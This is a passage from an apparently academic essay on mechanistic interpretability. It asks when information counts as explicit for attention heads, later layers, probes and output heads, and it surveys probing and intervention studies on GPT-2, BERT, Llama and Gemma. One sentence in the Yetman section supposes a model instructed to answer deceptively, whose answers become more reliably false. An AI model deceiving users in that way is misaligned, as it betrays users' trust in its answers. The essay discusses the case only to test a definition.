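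In larger models this score was very noisy. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) studied GPT-2 small, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions and whose heads have 64. Pairs of heads known to interact didn't reliably score higher than random pairs. The paper then split each head's matrix into 64 parts by singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple matrices that each read one direction and write one direction. Individual parts did stand out. For example, one part of a head in layer 8, when paired with a particular head in layer 9, scored five standard deviations above the average for its head.

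Both heads help the model complete sentences such as "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to". The layer 9 head copies a name from earlier in the text, and several "inhibition heads", including the one in layer 8, keep it from copying the name that occurs twice. Merullo and colleagues measured how much more the copying head attended to "Mary" than to the first "John". In most of the inhibition heads, removing the highest-scoring part reduced this difference by 7 to 14%.

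They also replaced an inhibition head's output with larger and smaller multiples of the direction that its key part writes. This switched the copying head's attention between the first and second names, whatever the names were. So the copying head reads, from a single direction, something close to the proposition that the first name is the repeated one. The result fits equally well with the head reading an instruction not to copy the first name.

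With longer lists, one direction is not enough. Merullo and colleagues gave the model a list of objects, repeated the list with one object missing, and had it name the missing one. By varying three inhibition parts together, they could steer the copying head to different places in the list. The region that selected each object shrank as the list grew, and at around nine or ten objects the regions began to break up. Setting the three parts to suit the right answer raised accuracy on three-object lists from 64% to 86%, so the copying head could evidently use a better signal than it normally received.

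Merullo and colleagues found no such narrow channel for keys, and their method didn't cover models that rotate queries and keys, as Llama does. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, handled the rotation by applying it to the activations beforehand. For a single prompt, they look for a small set of signals whose removal would make a head stop attending where it does. Each signal is what one earlier component writes along one direction that the head reads to compute its queries or keys. In GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B, most heads they traced depended on a single direction in a given case.

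A head doesn't always read the same direction, however. When Franco and colleagues gave models the naming task in four languages, the models used many of the same heads but often different signals. One head can therefore read several contents, and an experiment with one kind of prompt may reveal only some of them. It is also often unclear what the contents are. Franco and colleagues had one language model describe each signal in a few words and another check whether the description fitted the texts where the signal was strongest better than it fitted random texts. The descriptions passed this test for 63% of signals in GPT-2 small but only 31% in Gemma.

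*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) measures how visible a subspace is to different attention heads, meaning how strongly each head's query or value matrix responds to it. The subspace carries the answer to a question about what a character believes. It is far more visible to some heads than to others, and the heads that respond most are in later layers.

*LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (2025) reports that certain heads in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model pick out the items in a list that meet a condition, such as having a given profession. Information about the condition is concentrated in a few directions of the queries and keys. If the query carries the condition and the key carries the item, a high score amounts to the proposition that the item meets the condition. That proposition needn't be explicit in either position's activation alone, because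 the head computes it by comparing the two. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) likewise explains where heads attend by how features interact.

All this work takes a head, or a direction within a head, as the reader. *Beyond Components* (2025) finds that different directions inside one head have separate functions, which suggests that a head is too large a unit. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) found that a head can also be too small. They split the weight matrices of a four-layer language model into parts that each read a single direction. They trained the parts so that the model would need only a few of them for any given input, and would produce nearly the same output whichever of the others were removed. The parts in attention layers typically span several heads. In one case,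 a part of the query matrix that responds to certain forms of "to be" works with a part of the key matrix to detect "it" followed by such a verb.

If Bushnaq and colleagues are right about larger models too, a proposition could be explicit for a reader that the standard diagram of a transformer doesn't show. The subspace count would still hold for each head, but it would describe only part of a reader.

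### A probe with the shape of a head

The directions a head can't read depend on its weights, and a head with different weights could read some of them. Finding out what a head of a given design could extract therefore requires a search over weights. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2022) proposes doing this with a probe that has the same architecture as the component it stands for.

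The principle explains when other kinds of probe are appropriate. A linear probe suits the output head because the head is linear apart from the final conversion to probabilities. A very powerful probe estimates the mutual information, which Pimentel and colleagues take to be the same for every layer as for the sentence.

They applied the principle to attention heads, with syntax as the information to be extracted. A dependency tree links each word of a sentence to the word it depends on. In "The dog chased the cat", "dog" and "cat" depend on "chased", and each "the" depends on its noun. The probe receives a model's activations $r_1, r_2, \dots$ and computes attention shares with matrices $K$ and $Q$ of its own:

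$$\alpha_{ij} = (K r_i) \cdot (Q r_j), \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{e^{\alpha_{ij}}}{\sum_{j'} e^{\alpha_{ij'}}}.$$

It then treats each share as the strength of a possible link between two words, and gives a tree $a$ the probability

$$q(a \mid r) = \frac{\prod_{(i,j) \in a} w_{ij}}{\sum_{a'} \prod_{(i,j) \in a'} w_{ij}}.$$

The numerator multiplies the shares of all the links in the tree, and the denominator adds up the same product for every possible tree. There are too many trees to list, but a theorem from graph theory gives the sum directly. Pimentel and colleagues froze the language model's weights and trained only $K$ and $Q$, on sentences with known trees. The probe's queries and keys each had 64 numbers, as in the heads of the models they studied.

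They measured the result as usable information, with $\mathcal V$ as the set of all probes of this form. Using a larger network, they estimated that an English sentence carries about 31.2 bits of information about its tree, enough to single out one tree from about 2.5 billion equally likely ones.

| Model | Best layer | Bits extracted | Share of 31.2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 7 | 28.0 | 90% |
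| RoBERTa | 9 | 25.5 | 82% |
| ALBERT | 7 | 27.7 | 89% |

The 3.2 bits that the probe misses in BERT correspond to a choice among about nine equally likely trees. The probe also extracted most of the syntactic information from BERT's activations in Basque, Tamil and Turkish. It did not do so with an untrained model of the same design, so training had put the activations into a form from which a probe structured like an attention head could read syntax.

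Earlier work on syntax had used probes with a single matrix in place of $K$ and $Q$. Such a probe must give "dog" the same score for "chased" as it gives "chased" for "dog", although only one of the words depends on the other. Pimentel and colleagues tested this symmetric version as a baseline, and its best result in English was 23 bits. Relying on it would underestimate by 5 bits what an attention head could extract from the same activations.

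Pimentel and colleagues then replaced the probe's shares with those that BERT's own heads compute, and checked how many words these attached correctly. None of the heads produced a structure that strongly resembled a syntax tree, and even the best head attached far fewer words correctly than the probe did.

The probe's training searches over all the weights a head could have, while BERT's heads have only the weights they learned. So the tree is largely explicit in BERT's activations if "explicit for a head" means that a head of this design could read it, but the experiment gives no evidence that the tree is explicit if the phrase means that one of BERT's own heads reads it. Pimentel and colleagues accept that what a component could extract may differ from what it does extract, and describe the first as an upper limit on the second.

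BERT's heads may still use syntax. A head that always attends from a verb to its subject would use part of the tree, but would score poorly as a parser of whole sentences. Pimentel and colleagues also suggest that each head may rely on a different part of the information. Their upper limit applies to one head at a time, so several heads together might extract more than the probe did.

### Recalling a fact

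A dependency tree concerns the words of a sentence. When a model completes "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple", its heads seem to extract something about the world, and in this case researchers have studied the heads as training left them. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, examined about 1,200 such completions in each of two models, GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-J with 6 billion, using only cases where the model was right. They described three steps:

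1. Early MLP blocks add many facts about the subject to the activation at its last token, here "Music".
2. Information about the relation, being owned by, moves to the last position of the prompt.
3. In later layers, attention heads at the last position read from the subject's position and write the answer.

Geva and colleagues examined what an activation contained by applying the model's output head to it before the remaining layers had run and looking at the highest-ranked tokens. In the middle and upper layers, nearly half of the top 50 tokens for a subject were related to it. Cancelling the contributions of the early MLP blocks in GPT-2 cut this rate by about 88%.

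An attention layer counted as extracting the answer if the token its output most favoured was the model's final answer. At least one attention layer did this for 68.2% of the queries to GPT-2, and at least one MLP block did so for 31.3%. Blocking the last position from attending to the subject lowered the figure for attention to 30.2%.

In the extractions from the subject's position, the output head ranked the answer 999.5th on average out of about 50,000 tokens when applied to the subject's activation. After the attention layer read the same activation, the answer ranked first. This comes close to showing directly that explicitness depends on the reader, since the answer was much easier for the attention layer to extract than for the output head. But the comparison is limited because Geva and colleagues selected the cases in which attention ranked the answer first, and because the attention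 layer also had information about the relation, which the subject's activation lacked. They also note that applying the output head early gives only an approximate picture of what an activation contains.

The early MLP blocks affect what later heads can read. When Geva and colleagues gave later attention layers the subject's activation from an earlier layer, the extraction rate fell by up to half. The heads' weights were the same, so the drop came from the activation they received. This is an example of processing that makes information more usable for a particular reader.

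Geva and colleagues suggested that the last position uses the relation to query the subject for the right fact. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found that this is only part of what happens. Working mainly with Pythia-2.8B, they measured how much each head directly raised the score of each possible answer, and separated what the head had copied from the subject from what it had copied from the relation. They found several mechanisms that add up:

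- "Subject heads" read mainly from the subject and promote facts about it, whether or not the prompt asks for them. In "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still promotes "basketball".
- "Relation heads" read mainly from the relation and promote many possible answers, such as a range of countries, with little regard to the subject.
- "Mixed heads" do both.
- MLP blocks at the last position promote many answers that fit the relation, much as relation heads do.

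The subject heads are the clearest case of readers that differ. Chughtai and colleagues made each head attend only to the subject's last token and checked what it promoted. One head promoted the person's sport and another promoted the person's country, though both read the same activation. One head picked up basketball but no other sport. The researchers describe these heads as linear probes inside the model, because a head's output is a linear function of what it reads when its attention is fixed. Unlike the truth probes that people train, these heads help produce the model's answers.

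Their method shows what a head contributes directly to the output. But a "sport" head might also take in a person's country and write it in a form that only later components use. It may also do other things on other texts. Anthropic introduced HeadVis, a tool for studying heads, in its research series, the Transformer Circuits Thread, and warned there that a head can behave quite differently on broad data than on a specific dataset.

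A head that extracts "basketball" from Jordan's activation may not have extracted the proposition that Jordan plays basketball. That proposition consists of a subject, a relation and a sport. The head gets the subject from the position it attends to and the sport from the value it copies. The relation is absent from the head's output, much as the bee's dance has no element for nectar. It is in the head's weights, which pick out sports rather than countries. In Dennett's terms, the head represents the relation tacitly. The head's output at the last position promotes "basketball", but it needn't indicate whose sport it is or that anyone plays it.

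For many facts, no single head determines the answer. In a simplified example with the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of", the subject heads add 2 points each to "Italy" and "Rome", while the relation heads add 2 points each to "Italy" and "Spain". Each group alone leaves "Italy" tied with a wrong answer, but together they give "Italy" 4 points and "Rome" and "Spain" 2 each. If these were the only candidates, "Italy" would get a probability of about 79%. Neither group has extracted the fact that the Colosseum is in Italy, and the answer emerges only when a later reader reads the sum.

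## Later layers as readers, and the test of actual use

When several heads each supply part of an answer, only a component that reads their sum can extract it. In Llama that could be the next MLP block, a head ten layers further on, or the output head. Many experiments don't try to identify the component and instead treat everything above a given layer as one reader. The researcher changes an activation, lets the rest of the network run, and looks at the answer. This is convenient, but it makes the reader very powerful, and nearly everything can count as explicit relative to a powerful enough reader.

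### The collapse problem

Let $h_l$ be the network's activations after layer $l$, at all token positions together. Let $T$ be the computation that the network performs between layer $l$ and a later layer $m$, so that $h_m = T(h_l)$. Suppose that the layers above $m$ extract a proposition from $h_m$ by computing some function $g$. Then

$$g(h_m) = g(T(h_l)),$$

so the layers above $l$, which compute $T$ and then $g$, extract the same proposition from $h_l$. Anything explicit at a late layer for the layers above it is therefore explicit at every earlier layer too. At the very bottom, where the activations are only codes for separate tokens, everything that the network will ever work out about the text is already explicit. If we allow readers of unlimited power, and not just the layers the network happens to have, then everything the input determines is explicit there. The word would no longer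 mark any difference between one layer and another.

The retina raises the same problem. A sufficiently specialised decoder could recover an object's identity from the retina's output, and Baker and colleagues point out that the average person's brain contains such a decoder. On this reading, a person's retina represents object identity for that person, but not for an eavesdropper with less computing power. They compare the retina to an encrypted file, which arguably represents its original contents only for those who have the key and the means to use it.

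Both examples support the idea that explicitness depends on the reader, but the file example also shows how much a reader can contribute, since the key isn't in the file. Similarly, Llama's later layers contain billions of weights, which store facts as well as methods. If those layers classify "The city of Paris is in France" as true, the geographical knowledge may have come from their weights. Calling the statement's truth explicit in the input would then attribute to the input information that the reader supplied.

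Pohl and colleagues note that sophisticated models can already decode an object's category from early visual areas, and that later areas can't gain information about it. But two other measures tend to increase in later areas: specificity, the share of a response's variation that the category explains, and invariance, which is high if other features, such as the object's orientation, make no further difference to the response. These measures can distinguish later stages from earlier ones without mentioning a reader. A residual stream, however, carries so many contents at once that any one proposition explains a tiny share of its variation, so the stream will be specific to almost none of them at any layer. A single direction in the stream might be much more specific, but we would then have to explain why that direction matters more than the others, and the obvious explanation is that something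 reads it.

### How far ahead a reader may look

Neuroscientists avoid the collapse with their linear-decoder convention, which allows only one further step. Object identity is not explicit in the retina under this convention, because extracting it takes several more stages.

In a transformer, a step could be one attention head, one MLP block or a whole layer, and whether a proposition counts as explicit may depend on which we choose. The rule should allow the reader to be any single later component, not just the next layer, as long as the information reaches it in the same form. Components add to the residual stream without automatically erasing what is there, so a head in layer 20 can read something that layer 5 wrote.

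Allowing a fixed number of layers, say four, is more generous but harder to defend. Four layers are an eighth of Llama, but they are the whole of the small model that Bushnaq and colleagues split into parts, so there the rule would bring the collapse straight back. A designer could also describe each layer as two, one for attention and one for the MLP block, and so halve how far the reader may look without changing the network at all. The one number that isn't arbitrary is the number of layers remaining. If a proposition would take ten more layers to extract, then at layer 28 of 32 it comes too late to affect the next token. (A model that writes out its reasoning can partly get round this, because it reads its own words back in from the first layer.)

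A graded scale avoids the cut-off. We can define the depth of a proposition at layer $l$ as the smallest number $k$ for which a simple reader, such as a linear probe, can extract it from $h_{l+k}$. For affirmative statements about cities, the experiments of Poulis and colleagues put truth at a depth of about 4 in Llama's input and 0 at layer 4, so the scale still distinguishes the two. The depth is greater if the same probe must also classify negated statements correctly, because probes trained on affirmative statements did so only in the middle layers.

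Depth has defects too. It counts a layer that only moves information to the final full stop the same as a layer that draws an inference. It is also undefined when the network discards the information, even if one differently trained layer could have extracted it. The one-step rule seems better for a claim about a particular component, while depth is more useful for comparing layers.

### Information, usability and use

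None of these limits requires that anything in the network actually read the state. Baker and colleagues sort the ways in which scientists and philosophers use the word "representation" into three levels, and only the last of them has this requirement:

- At Level 1, a state represents whatever it carries information about. A person's heart rate represents how excited they are.
- At Level 2, the system must also be able to use the information. It has to bear on the system's goals, or come in a format that the system could work with, or both.
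- At Level 3, the system must in fact use the state, so that it makes a difference to behaviour or to later processing.

Suppose someone watches a field of moving dots and judges which way they drift overall. Parts of the nervous system carry information about single dots or small clusters. All these parts represent direction at Level 2, because their information might help with the judgment, but only those that affect the judgment represent direction at Level 3. Pohl and colleagues cite an experiment of this kind by Salzman, Britten and Newsome (1990), who stimulated neurons in monkeys' brains that respond most strongly to a particular direction of motion. The monkeys' reports shifted towards that direction.

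Level 3 isn't just a stricter version of Level 2, because showing that a state matters to behaviour doesn't show that any content is explicit in it. The components that respond to the state might need many more steps to extract anything. Baker and colleagues note that researchers have known for decades that certain cells drive a frog's strike at its prey, but still dispute what those cells represent and in what format.

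The levels also help to explain why papers about decoding so often talk about use. In an informal poll at a 2024 conference, Baker and colleagues asked people who chose to stop at their poster which level they used when thinking about representations and which they used when publishing. Some thought at Level 3 and published at Level 2, but nobody published at a higher level than the one they thought at.

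### Does anything have to read it?

Explicitness can hardly be a Level 1 notion, because of the collapse problem. It is harder to choose between Level 2, which requires only that a reader be able to extract the proposition, and Level 3, which requires that the reader actually extract it.

The best argument that possible reading is enough for explicitness starts with ordinary writing. A sentence in a closed book is explicit for anyone who reads English, even if nobody opens the book. In a transformer, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activations at "Jordan" are exactly the same in "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" and "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Suppose a head extracts his sport from those activations in the first prompt and attends elsewhere in the second. If explicitness required actual reading, the sport would be explicit for that head only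 in the first prompt, even though the activations and the head's weights are the same in both. We would also lose a way to say that the model could have answered a question it wasn't asked.

A second reason not to require present use is that such a definition leaves out stored items that will matter later, after further learning. Baker and colleagues describe someone who has memorised a foreign phrase by its sound alone. The phrase doesn't help them understand anything until they learn the language.

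The best argument for requiring actual reading is that we usually ask whether a proposition is explicit to explain something. If a model asserts a falsehood and we want to know whether it answered against information it had, it doesn't help to learn that a component with other weights could have extracted the truth. Baker and colleagues say that Level 2 supports accounts of how a system possibly works, and only Level 3 supports accounts of how it actually works. Ramsey and colleagues likewise required beliefs to be causally active.

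A reasonable position in between is to keep the component's trained weights fixed but let the prompt vary. A proposition is explicit for the component if the component extracts it in some of the ordinary contexts in which it receives the state. The head that reads Jordan's sport qualifies even when the prompt draws its attention elsewhere, but a head that would need retraining to extract it doesn't. This also allows for Alice, who had two good reasons to go to her office but acted on only one. Explaining a given answer requires knowing whether the component extracted the proposition on that occasion, which is a separate question.

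### Harding's test for use

To show that a system uses a state, one has to intervene on that state, because it could predict what the system does without affecting it. In an example from Pohl and colleagues, a person decides whether to eat an apple, and activity from the brain area that represents ripeness spills over into an area with no part in the decision. Activity in the second area would predict both the ripeness and the decision without affecting either.

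Harding works out what such an intervention would have to do. She divides a system $S$ into an upstream part, which turns an input $s$ into an activation $h(s)$, and a downstream part, which turns $h(s)$ into the output. The downstream part can be all the layers above $h$. She also assumes a task, which is a set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is. Let $Z$ be a property of the inputs, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural.

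We know every multiplication the downstream part performs, but we can't tell from this how it treats information about $Z$. Harding therefore uses probes as stand-ins for that part. Her class $G_Z$ contains the probes that could plausibly decode $Z$ in a similar way to the downstream part. She suggests that these probes be linear and no larger than their accuracy requires, though later evidence might overturn these constraints. $G_Z$ resembles the class of readers in the definition of usable information, except that Harding chooses it to match a particular system.

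A probe $g$ assigns a probability to each possible label, and the entropy $H(g(h(s)))$ measures how uncertain it is. An intervention $a$ replaces $h(s)$ with $a(h(s))$. It satisfies the *ablate* condition if every successful probe in $G_Z$ becomes less certain:

$$H\big(g(a(h(s)))\big) > H\big(g(h(s))\big).$$

It satisfies the *control* condition for another property $Y$ if every successful probe for $Y$ gives nearly the same predictions as before:

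$$D_{KL}\big(g_Y(h(s)) \,\|\, g_Y(a(h(s)))\big) \approx 0.$$

Here $D_{KL}$ measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and is zero when they are the same. An ablate intervention must satisfy the ablate condition for $Z$ and the control condition for every other property.

A *modify* intervention makes the probes give a particular answer instead of making them uncertain. It moves every successful probe closer to some chosen probabilities $q$,

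$$D_{KL}\big(q \,\|\, g(a(h(s)))\big) < D_{KL}\big(q \,\|\, g(h(s))\big),$$

and it too must leave other properties alone. If $q$ is the true answer, Harding calls it a *correct* intervention.

She says that the system uses the information about $Z$ on an input if an ablate intervention makes the output worse "in an expected way", and that the activation misrepresents $Z$ if a correct intervention makes the output better in an expected way.

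In one of Harding's examples, a model has to fill the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us". It gives "waves" a higher probability than "wave", and we suspect it uses the information that "man" is singular. If a probe gives "singular" a probability of 99%, which is an entropy of 0.08 bits, we can change the activation until the probe gives 50%, or 1 bit. A model that uses this information should then give "waves" and "wave" about the same probability. In a similar case that Harding takes from a referee, a model that gave "is" 99% and "are" 1% should move towards 50% for each. If it moved to 99% for "was" instead, its output might be worse, but this wouldn't show that it had been using number. A modify intervention that made "man" plural should make "wave" more likely than "waves".

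The control condition matters because the same activation may also carry the sentence's grammatical structure. If the intervention damages that too, the model may no longer identify whether "man" or "children" is the verb's subject. It would then give "waves" and "wave" similar probabilities even if its information about number were intact.

No experiment can meet these conditions exactly, since nobody can train every probe or check every property. Harding suggests training several probes and treating them as a sample. For the control condition, one can compare the intervention's side effects with those of random changes of the same size. She uses her definitions to criticise a popular method that repeatedly trains a linear probe and deletes the direction it reads. Suppose the probes for $Z$ and $Y$ read directions $u_Z$ and $u_Y$ of length one, with $u_Z \cdot u_Y = 0.5$. Deleting $u_Z$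 changes the reading for $Y$ from $u_Y \cdot h$ to

$$u_Y \cdot h - 0.5\,(u_Z \cdot h),$$

so it disturbs $Y$ by half of whatever the activation contained along $u_Z$. Nonlinear probes may also still recover $Z$ afterwards, as they could in the two-bit example, where linear readers had nothing to lose.

Harding's test gives stronger evidence that a state is used than it does about which part of the network uses it. When the activation comes from an early layer, the downstream part is nearly the whole network, and much processing remains before the output. She proposes treating each following layer in turn as the downstream part and applying the output head early to see how that layer's prediction changes. This would show roughly where the information starts to have an effect, and so which layers might be the reader.

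The study of Gemma by Tiwari and colleagues comes close to this kind of test for truth. The directions that mattered only to the probe serve as the sort of baseline Harding asks for. Removing them flipped far fewer answers than removing the shared directions, which suggests that the model used something in the shared ones. But removing the shared directions left at least 73% of the answers unchanged. The model may have reached those answers another way, or it may have had a second copy of the same information.

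### Yetman's four conditions

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives a similar account that doesn't depend on a particular task. He takes four conditions to be jointly sufficient for a system's internal state to represent a feature, and leaves open whether they are necessary.

- Information: the state carries some mutual information about the feature.
- Exploitability: the system can adjust its behaviour to the state in a way that fits the content. Someone who can use a map of Toronto only to soak up spilled milk doesn't meet this condition.
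- Behaviour: exploiting the information enables the system to behave robustly with respect to the feature, meaning that small changes in circumstances don't upset the behaviour.
- Role: the state is a working part of the mechanism that produces the behaviour.

His "features" include propositions, so they suit this question better than Harding's properties do. He also thinks that a representation tied to one task explains too little. A map of Toronto helps its owner get between any two points in the city, and an account of what the map represents should cover all those trips.

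Harding requires that a representation be able to misrepresent, because correct representation should help to explain success and misrepresentation should help to explain failure. Yetman leaves out this condition and replies that neither explains anything without the procedure that uses the representation. Someone who holds an accurate map the wrong way round will reliably get lost, and a map that is right only about the highways will serve a driver who stays on them.

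The objection applies more to Harding's test than to the condition itself. If a driver always turns the opposite way from what the map indicates, correcting an error on the map could make the driving worse, and Harding's test would miss the error. Something similar could happen with a model told to answer deceptively, since correcting what it represents as true might make its answers more reliably false. Harding can reply that the model's task is then to deceive, so a more reliably false answer is a better output. Yetman's examples show only that a state can be wrong without making the system fail. They don't show that a state incapable of being wrong can represent a proposition. Since propositions can be false, an account that drops the condition has to explain the possibility of error some other way, as Millikan does with her Normal conditions.

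In practice, Yetman tests exploitability with small probes. He reasons that a large network can learn to extract whatever a small linear probe can, just as an adult can follow the clues in a scavenger hunt if a child can. This supports a claim about what the network could learn, but it doesn't show that the later layers can extract the same thing with their current weights. Some attention heads receive a direction that they can't read at all.

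His tests for behaviour and role use interventions, and his main example is a network trained to predict moves in Othello. Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained linear probes that recovered whether each square was empty, "mine" or "yours". When they added a vector to the activations to flip one square, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. But late in a game the network often computed its next move before it had computed the state of the board, presumably because by then nearly every empty square is a legal move. The board was just as explicit for the probe in these cases, even though the network hadn't needed it to choose the move.

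Interventions can also fail to reveal information that the network uses. Yetman compares this to a house that burns down because of a grease fire and a lightning strike at the same time. Either would have been enough, so preventing only one makes no difference. He suggests running the network again with different causes removed. But causes that are each sufficient have to be removed together. If a layer reads two copies of a fact and needs only one, it will behave normally when either is missing, just as it would if it read neither.

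### Information that the task doesn't need

Belinkov's example of a property that is useless for a model's task but still decodable comes from *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020). They studied networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In one experiment the useless property was tense. They collected 69,652 training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. They trained one set of networks on these pairs and another on the same number of pairs of mixed tense, and then trained probes to detect tense in new sentences.

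The probes did almost equally well on both. For one type of recurrent network, a design older than the transformer, they were right 82.8% of the time when the network had been trained on past-tense pairs and 82.9% when it had been trained on mixed ones. Guessing would have given 50%. Much of the information came from the word vectors, which had been trained earlier on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors, the figures fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still above chance and almost the same for both.

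They also built an artificial task in which the network had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, "a" or "b". In one version they inserted the letter "c" into a random half of the strings, where it had nothing to do with the answer. Probes could still detect the "c" well above chance, though less well when the network had fewer numbers to store each string in. Keeping irrelevant information apparently does a network little harm as long as it has room to spare.

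These experiments show that a network can carry information its task didn't need, which is slightly different from carrying information it doesn't use. A network trained only on the past tense might respond to a present-tense verb in an odd way that training never corrected. Ravichander and colleagues didn't intervene on the activations, but recommended that later work do so.

### Directions that nothing normally reads

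Interventions can produce the opposite mistake, in which pushing a state along some direction changes the answer although the network never normally uses that direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) called this an "interpretability illusion". A small example shows how it works. Let $x$ be 1 if a proposition is true and −1 if it is false, and suppose that a layer produces the state

$$h = (x,\; 0,\; x), \qquad \text{which the next layer reads as} \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3.$$

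So $y = x$, which is the right answer. The next layer computes it from $h_3$ and does not use $h_1$, which also carries the proposition. The layer would respond strongly to $h_2$, but $h_2$ is always zero. Makelov and colleagues call a direction like $h_2$ dormant.

Now consider the direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which combines the ignored number with the dormant one. A probe that reads along $v$ gets $x/\sqrt{2}$, so it can tell perfectly whether the proposition is true. Next, take the state for a true proposition, $(1, 0, 1)$, and give it the value along $v$ that it would have had if the proposition were false. This subtracts 1 from each of the first two numbers:

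$$(1, 0, 1) \;\to\; (0, -1, 1), \qquad y = 2\cdot(-1) + 1 = -1.$$

The answer flips, just as it would if the next layer read the proposition along $v$. But it flips because the intervention uses the variation in $h_1$ to change $h_2$, which is constant on ordinary inputs. The network would never produce the new state $(0, -1, 1)$ itself. Harding raises a related worry that an intervention may push an activation so far from its usual values that the system behaves strangely.

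A researcher who relied on the one probe and the one intervention could wrongly conclude that the state along $v$ meets all four of Yetman's conditions. Harding's definition rules this out because it requires a modify intervention to change the output of every successful probe, and a probe that reads only $h_3$ still outputs "true" after the intervention. Checking the part of $v$ to which the next layer responds would also reveal the mistake, because that part, here $h_2$, doesn't vary with the proposition on ordinary inputs.

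Makelov and colleagues reported real cases in two settings: choosing between names such as John and Mary, and recalling facts. Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because it also covers some intuitive explanations that researchers would want to keep. They also argued that the reported cases came from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and tested their interventions. The dispute is partly about how common such cases are, which the toy example can't settle. But the example does show that a component can be sensitive to a push without reading what the pushed direction carries. The intermediate position on possible and actual reading must count only contexts in which the network itself produces the state.

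### Interventions can collapse too

If decoders are unlimited, everything counts as explicit, and requiring causal use does not by itself prevent this collapse. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses what it takes for a network to carry out a given algorithm. In one example, a system is given two pairs of objects and must determine whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or both are mismatched. Two diamonds and two smiling faces are alike, since both pairs match. The natural algorithm computes $B_1$, whether the first pair matches, and $B_2$, whether the second does, and then compares them.

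They also describe a circuit that works differently. One unit, $D_1$, records whether the first pair matches, but nothing reads it. Another, $D_2$, computes the final answer directly from all four objects, and the output copies it. Yet if we let $B_1$ stand for $D_1$, and $B_2$ for whether $D_1$ and $D_2$ agree, the circuit's states correspond to those of the natural algorithm on every input. Imitating a change to $B_1$ then requires replacing the function that $D_2$ computes as well as changing $D_1$. If we allow such interventions, the circuit counts as carrying out the natural algorithm and as using the information about whether the first pair matches.

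According to Geiger and colleagues, Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved that a network can be mapped onto any algorithm, so that it counts as an implementation of that algorithm, if the network gives the same answers, is large enough, and loses roughly no information between layers. The mapping plays the same role as the all-powerful decoder described earlier. In their experiments, Sutter and colleagues found such mappings very hard to learn, even when they knew the mappings existed.

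Geiger and colleagues accept the permissive definition as a minimal notion of carrying out an algorithm, but they think that not every algorithm a network carries out in this sense explains much. Most researchers allow only linear mappings, usually because a later component could plausibly read a linear code. Geiger and colleagues think the right restriction may differ between kinds of system, and they look to new cases for guidance. For example, if a child who solved the task with shapes and faces really compares two judgments of sameness, she should also succeed when the second pair is arrows pointing up or down.

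The same test applies to claims about what later layers read. A researcher can fit a mapping to one set of prompts and then check whether it predicts the effects of interventions on a different kind of prompt. If it does, the most likely explanation is that some later component reads the state in roughly the way the mapping assumes. A test of a truth direction could start with negated statements, because a direction fitted to affirmative statements may track only how closely the terms in a statement are associated.

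## Output heads and outside probes as readers

Whatever a network's layers extract, it can affect the model's answer only by changing the activation that reaches the output head. The head has one list of numbers for every token in the vocabulary, which makes about 128,000 lists in Llama-3.1-8B. It takes the dot product of each list with the final activation and converts the resulting scores into probabilities. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) writes this as

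$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{f(x)\cdot g(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{f(x)\cdot g(y')}},$$

where $f(x)$ is the final activation for the text $x$ and $g(y)$ is the list for token $y$. The conversion of scores into probabilities is called softmax, and attention heads use it too.

### A linear probe for every pair of tokens

Suppose a user has asked a yes-or-no question. Dividing the probability of one answer by that of the other cancels the denominator and leaves

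$$\ln\frac{p(\text{Yes} \mid x)}{p(\text{No} \mid x)} = f(x)\cdot u, \qquad u = g(\text{Yes}) - g(\text{No}).$$

If the model may answer only "Yes" or "No", the probability of "Yes" is $\sigma(f(x)\cdot u)$, where $f(x)$ is the final hidden state and $u$ is the output vector for "Yes" minus the one for "No". This has the same form as a linear truth probe, and the head contains one for every pair of tokens, about eight billion. A researcher can choose a probe's direction and threshold to suit the question, but training has fixed the head's directions, and its threshold is always zero. A fact encoded in a direction orthogonal to $u$ doesn't affect the choice between "Yes" and "No", even if a separate probe could easily decode it.

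Training pushes information into a form the head can use. If $y^*$ is the token that actually came next, the loss is $L = -\ln p(y^* \mid x)$, and its derivative with respect to the final activation is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial f} = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\,g(y) - g(y^*).$$

Gradient descent changes the earlier layers so that the final activation moves towards the output head's list of weights for the correct token and away from the lists for incorrect tokens to which the model assigned probability. Information that a layer computes about the next token lowers the loss only if it eventually changes the dot products between the final activation and these lists.

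This explains why the correct token becomes easy to read, but not why a whole concept, such as gender, should have a single direction. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, studied a simplified model in which texts and next tokens both reflect a set of yes-or-no concepts. "King" and "queen" differ only in gender, as do "man" and "woman". Suppose that, in every context that leaves gender open, the model gives the same odds for "king" over "queen" as for "man" over "woman". Then

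$$f(x)\cdot\big(g(\text{king}) - g(\text{queen})\big) = f(x)\cdot\big(g(\text{man}) - g(\text{woman})\big)$$

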